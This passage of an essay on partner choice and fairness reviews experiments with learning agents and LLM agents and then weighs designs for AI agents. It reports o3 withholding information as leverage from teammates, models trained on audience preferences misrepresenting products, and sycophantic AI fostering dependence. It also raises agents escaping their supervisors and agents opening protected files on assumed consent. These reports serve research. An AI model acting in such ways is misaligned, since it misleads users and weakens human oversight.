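| Equal work, equal shares | Yes | 20% | 31% |
| More work, larger share | Yes | 11% | 3% |
| Equal work, unequal shares | No | 17% | 4% |
| Unequal work, equal shares | No | 33% | 46% |
| More work, smaller share | No | 19% | 6% |

The remaining 9 percent of runs in the last column ended in mixed arrangements that mostly rewarded harder work. Even so, when people could respond to each other's work, the most common result was for one group to work harder for the same share. In a single population without groups, equal work for equal shares emerged 60 percent of the time. Another 27 percent of the time, everyone took half even though some worked harder.

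Conventions therefore lead to equal shares fairly easily, but often fail to reward contributions. This may be a strength in describing how people live. Cochran and O'Connor point out that women in many countries do more household work than men and have less free time, even though most people say that equal work deserves equal rewards. The theory is less successful at explaining why people believe this.

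### Does the equity test favour partner choice?

The comparison somewhat favors partner choice, because Debove and colleagues built their 2017 model to produce proportional shares, while most of the rival models were built to explain a game in which nobody contributes anything. Those models can't be tested for proportional shares until somebody adds contributions to them. Even Cochran and O'Connor's results are not directly comparable with the 2017 simulations, because in their model work beyond the minimum produces nothing, whereas in the simulations each person's contribution adds to the total.

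The test also assumes that people want proportional shares, which is only partly true. In the Norwegian investment experiment described earlier, most participants followed other rules. A theory that always predicted exact proportionality would not describe those people either.

Partner choice does less well than Schank and Miller's model at explaining the gap between what people offer and the least they will accept. In the 2017 simulations, offers were almost identical to the smallest shares that others would accept, but in experiments they are about 14 percentage points higher. A supporter of partner choice could say that responders in a laboratory settle for less than usual because they have no other partner to turn to, while proposers offer what would be fair elsewhere. Testing this would require measuring both offers and minimums while varying how easily responders can find another partner.

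Still, a complete theory of fairness should pass the equity test. The economist Ehud Kalai showed in 1977 that people could settle a series of bargains by keeping their gains in fixed proportions, but noted that it was harder to say what the proportions should be. Partner choice offers an answer, since what people could get elsewhere determines the proportions. None of the rival models described here has an equally specific answer.

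### Which theories could be true together?

Commitment and partner choice are compatible explanations. Someone known to refuse bad terms may get better offers from an existing partner, and someone known to be fair may attract new partners. Akdeniz and van Veelen say that commitment can work through partner choice but does not need it. Partner choice could also work through cultural evolution, which the simulations of partner choice do not rule out. Birth intervals could have made stinginess less profitable at the same time.

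The theories differ on what determines the size of the shares. If partner choice is the main influence, shares should follow what people contribute and what they could get elsewhere. If conventions matter more, two communities with the same work and alternatives could have different rules for generations, only because they started differently. If cultural group selection matters more, the surviving rule should be one that helps the group, even where some members could do better by leaving.

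A useful case would be a community where it suddenly becomes easier to change employers or fishing crews, while the work stays the same. Partner choice predicts that underpaid contributors will soon get larger shares. A convention could persist if the new employers or crews followed it too. Researchers would have to record both what people received and what they considered fair, before and after the change, because better bargaining power could raise someone's share without changing anyone's idea of fairness.

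An experiment could separate partner choice from commitment by independently varying whether responders can leave for another partner and whether proposers know what those responders have refused before. The 2015 experiment by Debove and colleagues showed that having alternative partners affects responders' shares. If a reputation for refusing raised shares just as much among responders who could not leave, partner choice would not be needed to explain equal division. Adding work to the experiment would then test the harder prediction that only people who can leave for another partner can get a larger share by contributing more.

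## Do artificial agents cooperate when they can choose their partners?

Researchers can use artificial agents to test, on a small scale, whether partner choice produces fairness. They can train two populations of selfish programs, let only one population choose partners, and compare what the programs learn. Nobody can run the same comparison on human evolution. The results can show whether partner choice can produce fairness in agents that start with no social instincts, but they can't show how humans evolved.

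Most of these experiments measure cooperation, not fairness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the rules fix what each player gets, so two players who cooperate have nothing to divide between them.

### Selfish agents that learn

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) used reinforcement learning to train agents to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that have brought it the most reward. Two cooperators got 3 points each, and two defectors got 1 each. If only one player cooperated, the cooperator got nothing and the defector got 4.

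In every round, each agent picked another to play with, and the chosen agent could not refuse. Agents knew only whether each of the others had cooperated or defected in its latest game. Agents earned points only by playing, with no extra points for being popular or helpful.

Agents paired at random quickly learned to defect every time. Agents that could choose their partners also defected at first, because they had not yet learned whom to pick. After about 2,500 episodes of training, they had learned to pick partners that had just cooperated and to defect against them, so cooperators played many more games than defectors. Cooperators earned nothing when exploited, but lost nothing either, and some of their extra games were with other cooperators. From about episode 5,000, agents learned to defect against partners that had defected and to cooperate with the rest. After about 15,000 episodes,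 a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation.

Anastassacos and colleagues call this final strategy tit-for-tat, although it differs from the version that won Axelrod's computer tournaments. The agent copies what its partner did in that partner's last game, which may have been with another agent. Once most agents do this, defecting lowers an agent's score. An agent that cooperates in two games in a row gets 6 points. If it defects in the first, it gets 4, but its next partner sees this and defects too, so it can get at most 1 more. Other agents also become less likely to choose it as a partner.

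This explains why cooperation lasts once tit-for-tat is common. Partner choice matters most before that, when it lets a few cooperators do well among many defectors. Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026) study a simpler case mathematically in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*. Their agents copy more successful neighbours and have stronger links with cooperators than with defectors. Two full cooperators interact at full strength, a cooperator and a defector at half strength, and two defectors not at all. Suppose that helping a neighbour at full strength uses up 1 unit and gives the neighbour 5. The model's equations then imply that cooperators earn more than defectors if they make up over a quarter of the population. If the neighbour gets only 3 units, they have to make up more than half. If everyone interacts equally with everyone else, defectors always earn more.

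When agents judge others by their last move, one that defects against a defector looks like a defector itself to the next agent choosing a partner. In the 2019 experiment, agents that always cooperated therefore earned the most for a while, although they depended on tit-for-tat agents to keep the defectors in check. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that a cheat could, conversely, cooperate occasionally to attract a partner and then exploit it. In their simulations, punishing one's own partner promoted cooperation more effectively when combined with partner selection and reputation than it did alone.

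### How much do agents need to know about each other?

Later researchers gave agents less choice and less information. In 2024, Chin-wing Leung and Paolo Turrini studied learning agents that could leave a partnership. Cooperation still emerged, so agents that can leave do not need to pick from the whole population. But these agents still knew their current partner's last action.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) used the same game but removed that knowledge, so an agent remembered only the last move that each of the others had made against it. Exploitation then became the most common outcome. Agents kept returning to familiar partners, picking only about 1.5 different ones per episode on average, and had little information for judging a partner whose behaviour changed.

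The researchers then let one randomly chosen bystander watch each game and remember both players' moves. Agents now picked about 4.3 different partners, and mutual cooperation became the dominant outcome.

| What agents can see | Population | Games ending in mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own games | 30 | under half |
| Their own games, plus one bystander per game | 30 | over 90% |
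| The same | 50 | about 85% |
| Their own games, plus two bystanders per game | 50 | over 90% |

Partner choice can therefore work without gossip among bystanders and without the perfect information that the simulations of fair shares assume. But the bystanders were never wrong about what they had seen, and the agents could not spread lies about each other. Real reputations are less reliable, so the same effect may require more than one witness.

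### When agents choose the wrong partners

Good information does not help if agents prefer partners who exploit them. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) used almost the same set-up as the 2019 experiment, but only some of its agents learned from the points they won. The others were rewarded for acting on a particular value, such as kindness, equality or aggression. Each population had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each of the other eight types.

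One type of agent had a rule against defecting on anyone who had just cooperated, and lost 5 units of reward whenever it broke the rule. These agents soon learned to cooperate nearly all the time. They also learned to pick partners that had just defected, because they could not break the rule with such partners. In the population where they were the majority, they mostly chose two of the most hostile types, which exploited them. Overall, they won fewer points than any other type.

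According to the partner-choice account, human fairness should work differently, because a fair person refuses both to exploit others and to be exploited. The rule-following agents were disposed not to exploit others, but their reward gave them no reason to avoid a bad partner.

Their choices also affected whether the selfish agents cooperated. In the 2019 experiment, selfish agents learned to cooperate because every agent wanted cooperative partners. In most of the mixed populations, the selfish agents kept defecting nearly all the time. The main exception was the population where most agents valued equality. There, the selfish agents cooperated in almost 40 percent of games. Agents that wanted to maximise the two players' joint points, or that valued kindness, brought cooperation in their own populations to around 70 percent, but the selfish agents in those populations did not learn to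 cooperate.

### Language models that pick and drop partners

An LLM agent uses a large language model to decide what to do and to carry it out over many steps. The model has learned from human writing, which is full of advice about trust and fairness, so the agent does not have to discover cooperation by trial and error. This makes the results harder to interpret, because the agent may cooperate for reasons unrelated to partner choice.

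Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, had eight agents play 16 rounds on a changing network. Each agent started with $1. In every round, it could either keep its money or pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each of them 10 cents. Agents could then drop a neighbour or add a new one, having seen what that agent had just done.

Cooperation depended heavily on the model. When four models played together, Mistral cooperated at least 94 percent of the time and Phi3 at most 37 percent. In groups that used a single model, the cooperative models tended to gain connections, while Gemma3, which cooperated less, lost them. Cooperation also varied with the instructions, from 65 percent under neutral wording to 89 percent when agents were told to maximise their own wealth and 93 percent when they were told to maximise society's. The 89 percent figure is what we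 would expect if agents had worked out that cooperating would keep their partners. But the experiment did not include a network that agents could not change, so we cannot tell how much partner choice contributed.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) compared partner choice with random grouping. Twelve agents played in three groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, each agent received 10 units and decided how many to put into a common fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally within the group. Members then rated one another. In one condition, these ratings determined who played together next, with bad ratings counting four times as much as good ones. In another, the groups were random.

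Agents could gain a lot by being in a group that contributed more. An agent that contributed 5 more units got only 2 back, a loss of 3. But if this got it into a group where the three others also contributed 5 more each, it gained 6 from their contributions. Yet choosing groups by ratings clearly raised contributions in only one of the four models, GPT-4o-mini, and by only 0.74 units. Agents gave bad ratings to members who contributed little, and those members became less likely to start the next group, but they hardly changed their behaviour in response. They adjusted much more when the group talked before contributing.

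This may be partly because the prompts told agents how cooperative to be, from not at all to fully. An agent that follows such an instruction is less free to change its behavior in response to its reputation. The models in both studies were also small, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

Other work suggests that LLM agents can use reputations but do not always use them well. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), agents played many rounds of Avalon, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest. Agents that could remember earlier games used reputations to choose teammates. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes an earlier system, RepuNet, in which agents cut ties with others based on reputation scores, but notes that RepuNet relied on researchers adding altruistic agents at the start. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) reports that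 language models tend to be too forgiving when they judge reputations, so they cannot reliably prevent exploitation in the long run.

### Is a reputation enough without a choice?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile for LLM agents in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one part of the study, an agent could know all about a bad partner and still have to play with it. The six models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and the weaker GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Newer models have since overtaken all six. Every agent was instructed to maximise its own points.

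The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 percent is what agents get if everyone defects and 100 percent is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection among models |
|---|---|---|
| A single game | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
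| New partners each round, whose recent games are visible | 32% | not measured |
| The same, plus the games of those partners' earlier partners | 23% | not measured |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% | 100% |
| A binding contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts did well because they make it easy to decide to cooperate. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. Suppose both players sign a contract under which a lone defector gives the other player 2 points. Each player then gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other or think about the future. The agents wrote the contracts themselves and voted on them, so one good proposal was usually enough for the whole group.

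Reputation did worse than repetition partly because agents were unsure about their new partners, which they mentioned in 58 percent of their decisions. They also failed to reward good behaviour, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. Giving agents more information made the results worse, perhaps because the models handle long histories badly. Tewolde and colleagues contrast their result with a 2001 experiment in which people seemed to give more when somebody else would repay them than when the person they had helped would.

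The reputation condition paired agents at random, which is its most important feature for the partner-choice account. Agents could read a bad partner's record but could not refuse to play. They could only defect in return, which might damage their own record. The result shows that these models made poor use of reputations when they could not choose their partners, but it does not show how they would have done with a choice.

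### Withholding help that costs nothing

In all these games, an agent gains something by not cooperating. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed that incentive. Ten agents, all using the same model, had to complete tasks that required several pieces of information. Other agents held most of the pieces each one needed, and a public list showed who had what. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece and kept a copy. The instructions were to cooperate and maximise everyone's total revenue. Agents that always asked for what they needed and sent what others asked for completed about 204 tasks.

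OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 percent as many tasks, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79 percent. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system granted every request, o3 reached 95 percent, so it was able to do the tasks. When the system made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15 percent.

The reasoning in the agents' private notes matches what they did. In 39 percent of its notes, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, and in one it called a piece "a great bargaining chip." Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes. However, a model's notes may justify a decision instead of causing it.

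Bargaining like this was pointless here because every agent was supposed to be working for the same total. It can make sense in a market, where a person with something valuable can ask for more, and some models seem to have applied the habits of a market to a team. Giving the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half of what was possible. Telling agents to send whatever others asked for raised its output by 83 percent.

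o3-mini's performance dropped from 50 percent to 17 percent when the system made the requests instead of the model. Unwillingness to share does not explain this drop alone, because an unwilling model should have done equally badly when it made its own requests. The automatic requests may have lacked something that o3-mini's own requests contained, such as an offer to send something in return.

Yadav and colleagues found no relation between how capable a model was and how well it did, but they tested only eight models, which is too few to rule one out, and all eight are now out of date. The experiment also gave agents no way to exclude those that withheld information, so it did not test whether the threat of losing partners would have worked as well as the bonus.

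### Do agents compare offers?

Agents that buy and sell for people will have many potential partners. Whether this leads to good treatment depends on whether the agents compare those partners. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which some agents represent customers and others represent businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves certain dishes and has free parking. It can search for businesses, ask them questions, receive proposals and pay.

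The agents did not compare offers well. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when the search tool worked perfectly, but results got much worse as the market grew. These were leading models in October 2025, and newer ones may be more careful.

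If choosers take the first acceptable offer, a business gains more by answering quickly than by making a generous offer. Noë and Hammerstein's 1994 model has a similar outcome, in which offers are hard to compare, nobody is choosy and offers stay poor. Agents can read hundreds of offers with little effort, so they could in principle be much choosier than people, but only if their developers make them compare the offers.

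Markets can also shape agents that never choose anything. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of 20 agents arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts.

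Agents earned 100 units for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer also brought a fine of 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80 percent of the time to avoid losing money. The other market had no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a small piece of text) they wrote. At first they wrote an average of 309 tokens per answer, which lost them 209 units a round and would have used up their starting balance of 1,000 in five rounds.

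| | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Payment for each token | 37% | 10% |
| No selection | 38% | 67% |

The agents were not told these rules and got no feedback, so they could not have planned these outcomes. In the second market, prompts that discouraged working through the problem survived because they saved tokens, and accuracy collapsed as a side effect. Without selection, accuracy tended to rise, but the change was not significant over ten runs.

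The agents in this market did not trade with or choose one another, so the study does not test partner choice. But it illustrates that the reason a trait spreads can differ from what an agent is trying to do. The partner-choice account uses the same distinction to explain fairness in anonymous games. The study also shows that selection favours whatever the market rewards. If customers choose agents by price because they cannot check the quality of their work, the agents that spread may be cheap and unreliable.

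### Do they share fairly?

Even when agents cooperate a lot, their payoffs can be very unequal. Under contracts in CoopEval, the average payoff was 80 percent of what full cooperation would bring, but the version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning got 114 percent and GPT-4o got 45 percent. A player can exceed 100 percent because contracts move points from one player to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 percent, though this figure is very uncertain. Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes too nice, a problem that usually disappeared once models that occasionally defected became rarer.

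Equal results do not require cooperation either. Tennant and colleagues measured how equally two players' points were distributed, on a scale from 0 when one player got everything to 1 when both got the same. Two cooperators with 3 points each score 1, and so do two defectors with 1 point each. The population in which most agents valued equality had the most equal results, but its agents reached them through mutual defection as often as through mutual cooperation.

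Researchers could test the partner-choice account of fairness more directly by giving LLM agents joint work and letting them divide the proceeds. As in the 2017 simulations by Debove and colleagues, some agents would produce twice as much as others, and the researchers would vary how quickly an agent that refused an offer could find another partner. If partner choice has the same effect on these agents, the more productive partner should get about two thirds of the total when switching is easy and less when it is hard. The hard-switching condition is essential because language models are trained on a great deal of text about equal and proportional shares. If the agents divided the proceeds in proportion to output even with partners who could not leave, their training would explain the result better than partner choice.

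## Should AI agents be designed around reciprocity and partner selection?

The partner-choice account holds that competition for partners made people fair, and it lends some support to three designs for AI agents. Developers could make agents that reward good partners and leave bad ones. They could make agents that are fair whatever others do, and leave the choice of partners to people. Or they could train agents to work out terms that everyone affected could accept, much as André and colleagues think human moral judgment does. All three kinds of agent would behave alike in most everyday dealings, but differently when the other party cheats, cannot leave or has nothing to offer.

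### Agents that give what they get

*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) proposes building reciprocity into LLM agents. Each agent would average how much a partner had cooperated over recent periods and raise or lower its own effort accordingly, within limits. In a team of coding agents, those that did good work would get the others' best effort, while those that left the work to others would get less help. The main attraction is that agents stop benefiting from free-riding, even if the developer has not foreseen every way to cheat.

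Language models do not always reciprocate by default. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people and agents chose between safer and riskier places to forage, first alone and then with a partner. Both people and agents gave some weight to their partner's preferences. People also reciprocated their partner's adjustments, but the agents showed no detectable reciprocity.

In a simpler game, a newer model did reciprocate. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. The model played much like tit-for-tat, but it punished defection for longer than people did. Participants cooperated in 49 percent of rounds when they could not talk to the model, and in 84 percent when they could chat with it before each series of rounds. With chat before every round, they cooperated at least as much with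 the model as others did with a human partner. Reciprocity therefore need not put people off, although long punishments could be a problem for customers who make an honest mistake.

An agent can also respond to unfairness by refusing a deal. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026), Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues modelled an ultimatum game with 100 simulated human proposers and 100 simulated human responders, who never swap roles. Proposers offer either half or 10 percent. Responders either accept both offers or insist on half. The simulated people tend to copy whoever earns more, while the AI agents among them never change strategy.

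AI proposers that always offered half did little good when people closely copied successful strategies. They gave half even to responders who would have taken 10 percent, so responders gained nothing by insisting on more. AI responders that refused 10 percent worked much better, because every refusal made low offers less profitable. In the hardest case, about 58 of these responders were enough to make both human populations fair.

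The most efficient agent was a proposer that knew what each responder would accept. It offered half to those who insisted on half and 10 percent to everyone else, which gave people a reason to insist. Only about eight of these agents were needed in the hardest case. But when Song and colleagues varied the size of the offers and how closely people copied success, this type made fairness almost universal in about half of the combinations they tried, compared with 88 percent for mixtures of the two simpler types.

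Song and colleagues call this proposer "discriminatory", and it does spread fairness by underpaying people who accept low offers. In the model, those people can start insisting on half, but many real people accept bad terms because they cannot afford to refuse. The model also assumes that the agent reads everyone's intentions perfectly, and it contains no partner choice, since nobody can leave for somebody else. An agent that turns down a low offer on a user's behalf also loses that user the deal, while much of the benefit goes to strangers who get better offers later.

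### Agents that are fair whatever others do

The AI company Anthropic comes close to this design in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its Claude models should behave. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party, without representing their interests. The document does not make this conditional on the other party's good behaviour. With other AI agents, Claude should be courteous if they are courteous too, and may treat them with suspicion if they prove hostile. Anthropic therefore combines steady consideration for people with some reciprocity towards machines. This consideration does not guarantee a fair split, since an honest and polite negotiator can still drive a hard bargain.

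The forum essay *Evolution and Ethics* gives a reason to prefer unconditional fairness. Selection made evolved creatures self-interested, but an artificial agent can have whatever goals its makers manage to give it. The partner-choice account explains how selfish animals could have come to care about fairness, but developers don't have to start with a selfish agent. People's freedom to choose among agents would then serve as a check on developers, who would lose customers if their agents were unfair.

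That check works only if people recognise the fairer partner. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 participants that tested this. In each round, a selector received 10 points and could keep or invest them in one of two candidates. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates a question. Investing tripled the points to 30, and the chosen candidate returned as many as they liked. In the mixed groups, half the candidates were bots that used GPT-4o.

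In the first experiment, bots returned 19.1 points on average and human candidates in the same groups returned 11.4. Jiang and colleagues' description of the bots as unusually generous depends on the standard used, since the bots were about fair if fairness means equal gains. If a candidate returns 20 points, the selector ends up 10 points better off than by keeping the money, and the candidate also gains 10.

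| | Chose a human | Chose a bot |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, bots not labelled | 45% | 41% |
| Second experiment, bots labelled, first two rounds | 53% | 36% |
| Second experiment, bots labelled, second half | 39% | 54% |
| Third experiment, bots not labelled, second half | 41% | 50% |

In the remaining rounds, selectors kept their points. When bots were unlabelled, selectors in the first experiment did not prefer them, although picking whoever wrote the longer message would have found a bot in 95 percent of the rounds that had any. Selectors credited humans with the bots' generosity. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues report in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, an earlier paper on the first two experiments, that selectors in the last round expected 13.7 points from human candidates, who returned 9.7. Labels at first made selectors avoid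 bots, even though they did not expect bots to return less. But labels also let selectors learn how each kind of candidate behaved, and they gradually came to choose bots more often than humans.

The third experiment lasted 18 rounds instead of 10. Bots eventually overtook humans even without labels, but more selectors stopped investing altogether. With labels, selectors moved their investments to the bots.

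So people can learn to choose fairer agents if they know which ones they are dealing with. But competition from the bots did not make the human candidates fairer. Players were anonymous and met in new combinations each round, so one generous person could do little to improve the reputation of humans in general. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, and future agents may be less generous, particularly if companies design them to make money.

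Labeling agents as AI can also do lasting harm when their partners have nothing good to learn about them. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. Every player was human, but the researchers presented some to the others as AI. In mixed groups, these players earned about 18 percent less per round than those presented as human.

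Other players left the "AI" players out slightly more often, but about 71 percent of the gap came from the worse terms the "AI" players got in deals they joined. Godazgar and colleagues found little sign that the gap shrank over ten rounds, or that it was smaller when they described the AI as acting for a person. People who send an agent to bargain for them may therefore get worse terms than they would in person, so an agent that accepts whatever others offer would serve them badly.

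Labels do not always have this effect. A meta-analysis, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), finds that people generally behave less prosocially towards artificial agents than towards humans. But in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people contributed nearly as much to a common fund in groups with a partner labelled AI as in groups with one labelled human. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes that much of the research pairs one person with one machine, so there is less evidence about mixed groups.

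### Agents that look for terms everyone could accept

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems should aim for the agreements that the people affected would reach under ideal conditions, with full information, unlimited time, and no deception, manipulation or coercion. An agreement must leave each person better off than their best outside option. Levine and colleagues cite as one of their inspirations André and colleagues' work on the Nash product, which is one way to compare possible agreements.

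The strongest argument for this target is that people disagree about values, and any other target risks letting one group impose its own on the rest. But no agent can convene everyone concerned before each decision. Levine and colleagues therefore propose several approximations:

- real negotiation, for instance in a citizens' assembly
- simulated negotiation, in which the agent works out what the people affected would say and agree to
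- asking what would happen if everybody acted on the same rule
- following an existing rule, as a record of what people have agreed before

An agent should choose the method with the best expected result after subtracting the resources it uses, such as computing time. Suppose following a rule brings an expected benefit of 10 units and uses 1, while simulating a negotiation brings 12 and uses 5. The rule is better, by 9 units to 7. If the stakes are ten times as high but resource use stays the same, simulation is better, by 115 units to 99.

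One example is a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If all the neighbours have agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, a police officer who doesn't know this would reasonably enforce the ban. An AI system that knew about the agreement, and understood the ban as a substitute for asking the neighbours each time, could justify an exception.

Levine and colleagues also tested language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when the collaborator cannot be reached. Following the usual rule gave the right answer in half of the cases, while breaking it would have benefited everyone in the rest. Models that followed rules answered briefly but did badly when the rule should have been broken. Those that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the most. Models that first chose a method came in between.

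However, the researchers wrote the answer key, and in the difficult cases the right answer was the one a simulated negotiation should produce. The result therefore shows that models can carry out the method, but not that the file's owner would have agreed. An agent trying to finish a task may too easily conclude that the owner would not mind. Asking the owner is safer whenever there is time, and the framework allows it.

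Another objection is that the Nash product depends on what each side could get without the other. Suppose a company and a worker can produce 100 units together. The company could get 60 without this worker, and the worker could get nothing elsewhere. The Nash product is then highest when the company takes 80 units and the worker 20, so an agent that maximised it would build the company's bargaining power into the terms it treated as fair. Levine and colleagues mention other possible targets, including terms that nobody could reasonably reject. The agent could also calculate as if both sides had equally good alternatives, which would give each 50 units. But somebody would have to decide that this is the right comparison, because the formula takes each side's alternatives as given.

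It is also unclear how many people such an agent could consider. *Bounded Morality* (2026) describes contractualist reasoning as looking closely at a few people's interests, which suits important decisions that affect few people. A model with millions of users would need a broader approach. An essay in Lawfare compares a related aim in Claude's constitution to Rawls's search for principles that citizens with different outlooks can all accept, and examines how widely that approach applies.

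### Do AI agents meet the theory's conditions?

The table compares the conditions that the partner-choice models require with the likely situation of AI agents.

| Condition | Hunters in the theory | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable outside options | Each can find another partner about as good | A company with millions of users hardly notices when one leaves |
| Easy switching | Other partners are close by | Often easy, unless one service holds the user's records or dominates the market |
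| Lasting identity | A cheat remains the same person | An operator can copy, rename or retrain an agent |
| Visible conduct | Partners can see how the meat is divided | Users may not recognise a bad deal |
| No resort to force | The strong cannot stop the weak from leaving | A system that controls something essential could dictate terms |

Partner choice depends on several conditions, and stable identity is the easiest to break. Suppose a bad reputation would lose an agent 100 units of future business, but its operator can start again under a new name for 5 units. Cheating that brings in 10 units is then profitable even if everyone finds out. The opposite problem arises when a developer changes the model but keeps the agent's name, because the agent's good record then belongs to a system that no longer exists.

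Even when an agent's identity is clear, users may not notice that it has served them badly, and so have no reason to replace it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* experiment (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Some versions of the market randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker Claude model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals about equally fair, at 4.06 for the weaker and 4.05 for the stronger on a scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair.

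Worse, users may prefer an agent that serves them badly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real personal conflict with an AI model that either took their side or did not. Those whose side it took rated its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, but they were also 10 percent less willing to repair the conflict.

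Competition can also favour agents that only seem trustworthy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models on sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated audiences had preferred. Most kinds of harmful content became more common, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Disinformation rose from 1.7 to as much as 4.8 percent of one model's social media posts, but fell in the other's. Most of the changes were small in absolute terms. In one check with real people, participants preferred a trained model's sales pitches 56 percent of the time, and that model misrepresented products slightly more often than it had before training.

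Even a well-informed market protects only the people who take part in it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the user and the flattering model might both be satisfied, while the friend on the other side of the quarrel never gets an apology. Two agents could agree on a deal that benefits both of their users but pollutes a third person's water, and neither user would have a reason to leave. Contractualist agents have an advantage here, provided they consider everyone affected and not only those taking part.

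In the long run, the most important condition is that partners need each other, because partner choice gives people no leverage over an agent that loses nothing when they leave. Suppose two copies of an AI system could produce 200 units together, and two people could produce 2. A person and one copy would then produce 101 units together. Under the rule of proportional shares that evolved in Debove and colleagues' simulations, the person would get 1 unit and the system's owner would get the other 100. If the system could do everything with its own copies, it would not need to offer the person even that 1 unit.

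Partner selection also raises a problem of control, because an agent that could leave its supervisors as a hunter can leave a camp would be hard to correct. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes a form of mutualism in which both people and AI-supported systems gain, while people keep authority over goals and important exceptions. On that view, an agent might choose suppliers or collaborators for its user, but not its own supervisors.

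### Should fairness depend on what people can do in return?

An agent may have good reason to treat people differently because of how they have behaved. A shopping agent that keeps dealing with a seller who never delivers is no use to its owner. Treating people differently because of their power is much harder to justify, and the discriminatory proposer in Song and colleagues' model does this. Outside the model, it would often underpay the people with the least money, time or knowledge, even though they had done nothing wrong.

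The partner-choice account does not support building such an agent either. An agent that is fair only to those who can retaliate or leave resembles Bob, the calculating partner people would reject in favor of Ann. The account also has difficulty with people who can never return help, and so does this agent, since mutual insurance gives a machine no reason to help someone whose needs it will never share.

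A defender of reciprocal agents could answer that people exploit unconditional kindness. Anwar and Georgalos cite evidence that in games played only once and without communication, people cooperate less with an AI partner than with a human one and feel less guilty about exploiting it. But *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* reports that participants contributed slightly more alongside a partner that always cooperated than alongside one that cooperated conditionally. The risk of exploitation probably depends on the stakes, but an agent can protect itself without becoming unfair. It can refuse to deal again with someone who has cheated and still offer everyone else the same terms, including those who would have to accept worse ones.

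### Reputation systems and training

Some of the missing conditions could be restored. A reputation system could attach an agent's record to the company that runs it, so that renaming the agent would not erase its record, and could note when the underlying model changed. Independent testers could compare the prices that different agents obtain, which participants in Project Deal could not easily do. Labels would help people learn, as they did in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Records alone may not be enough, since the language models in CoopEval used them poorly when they could not choose their partners. None of these measures would help people who have no alternative partner.

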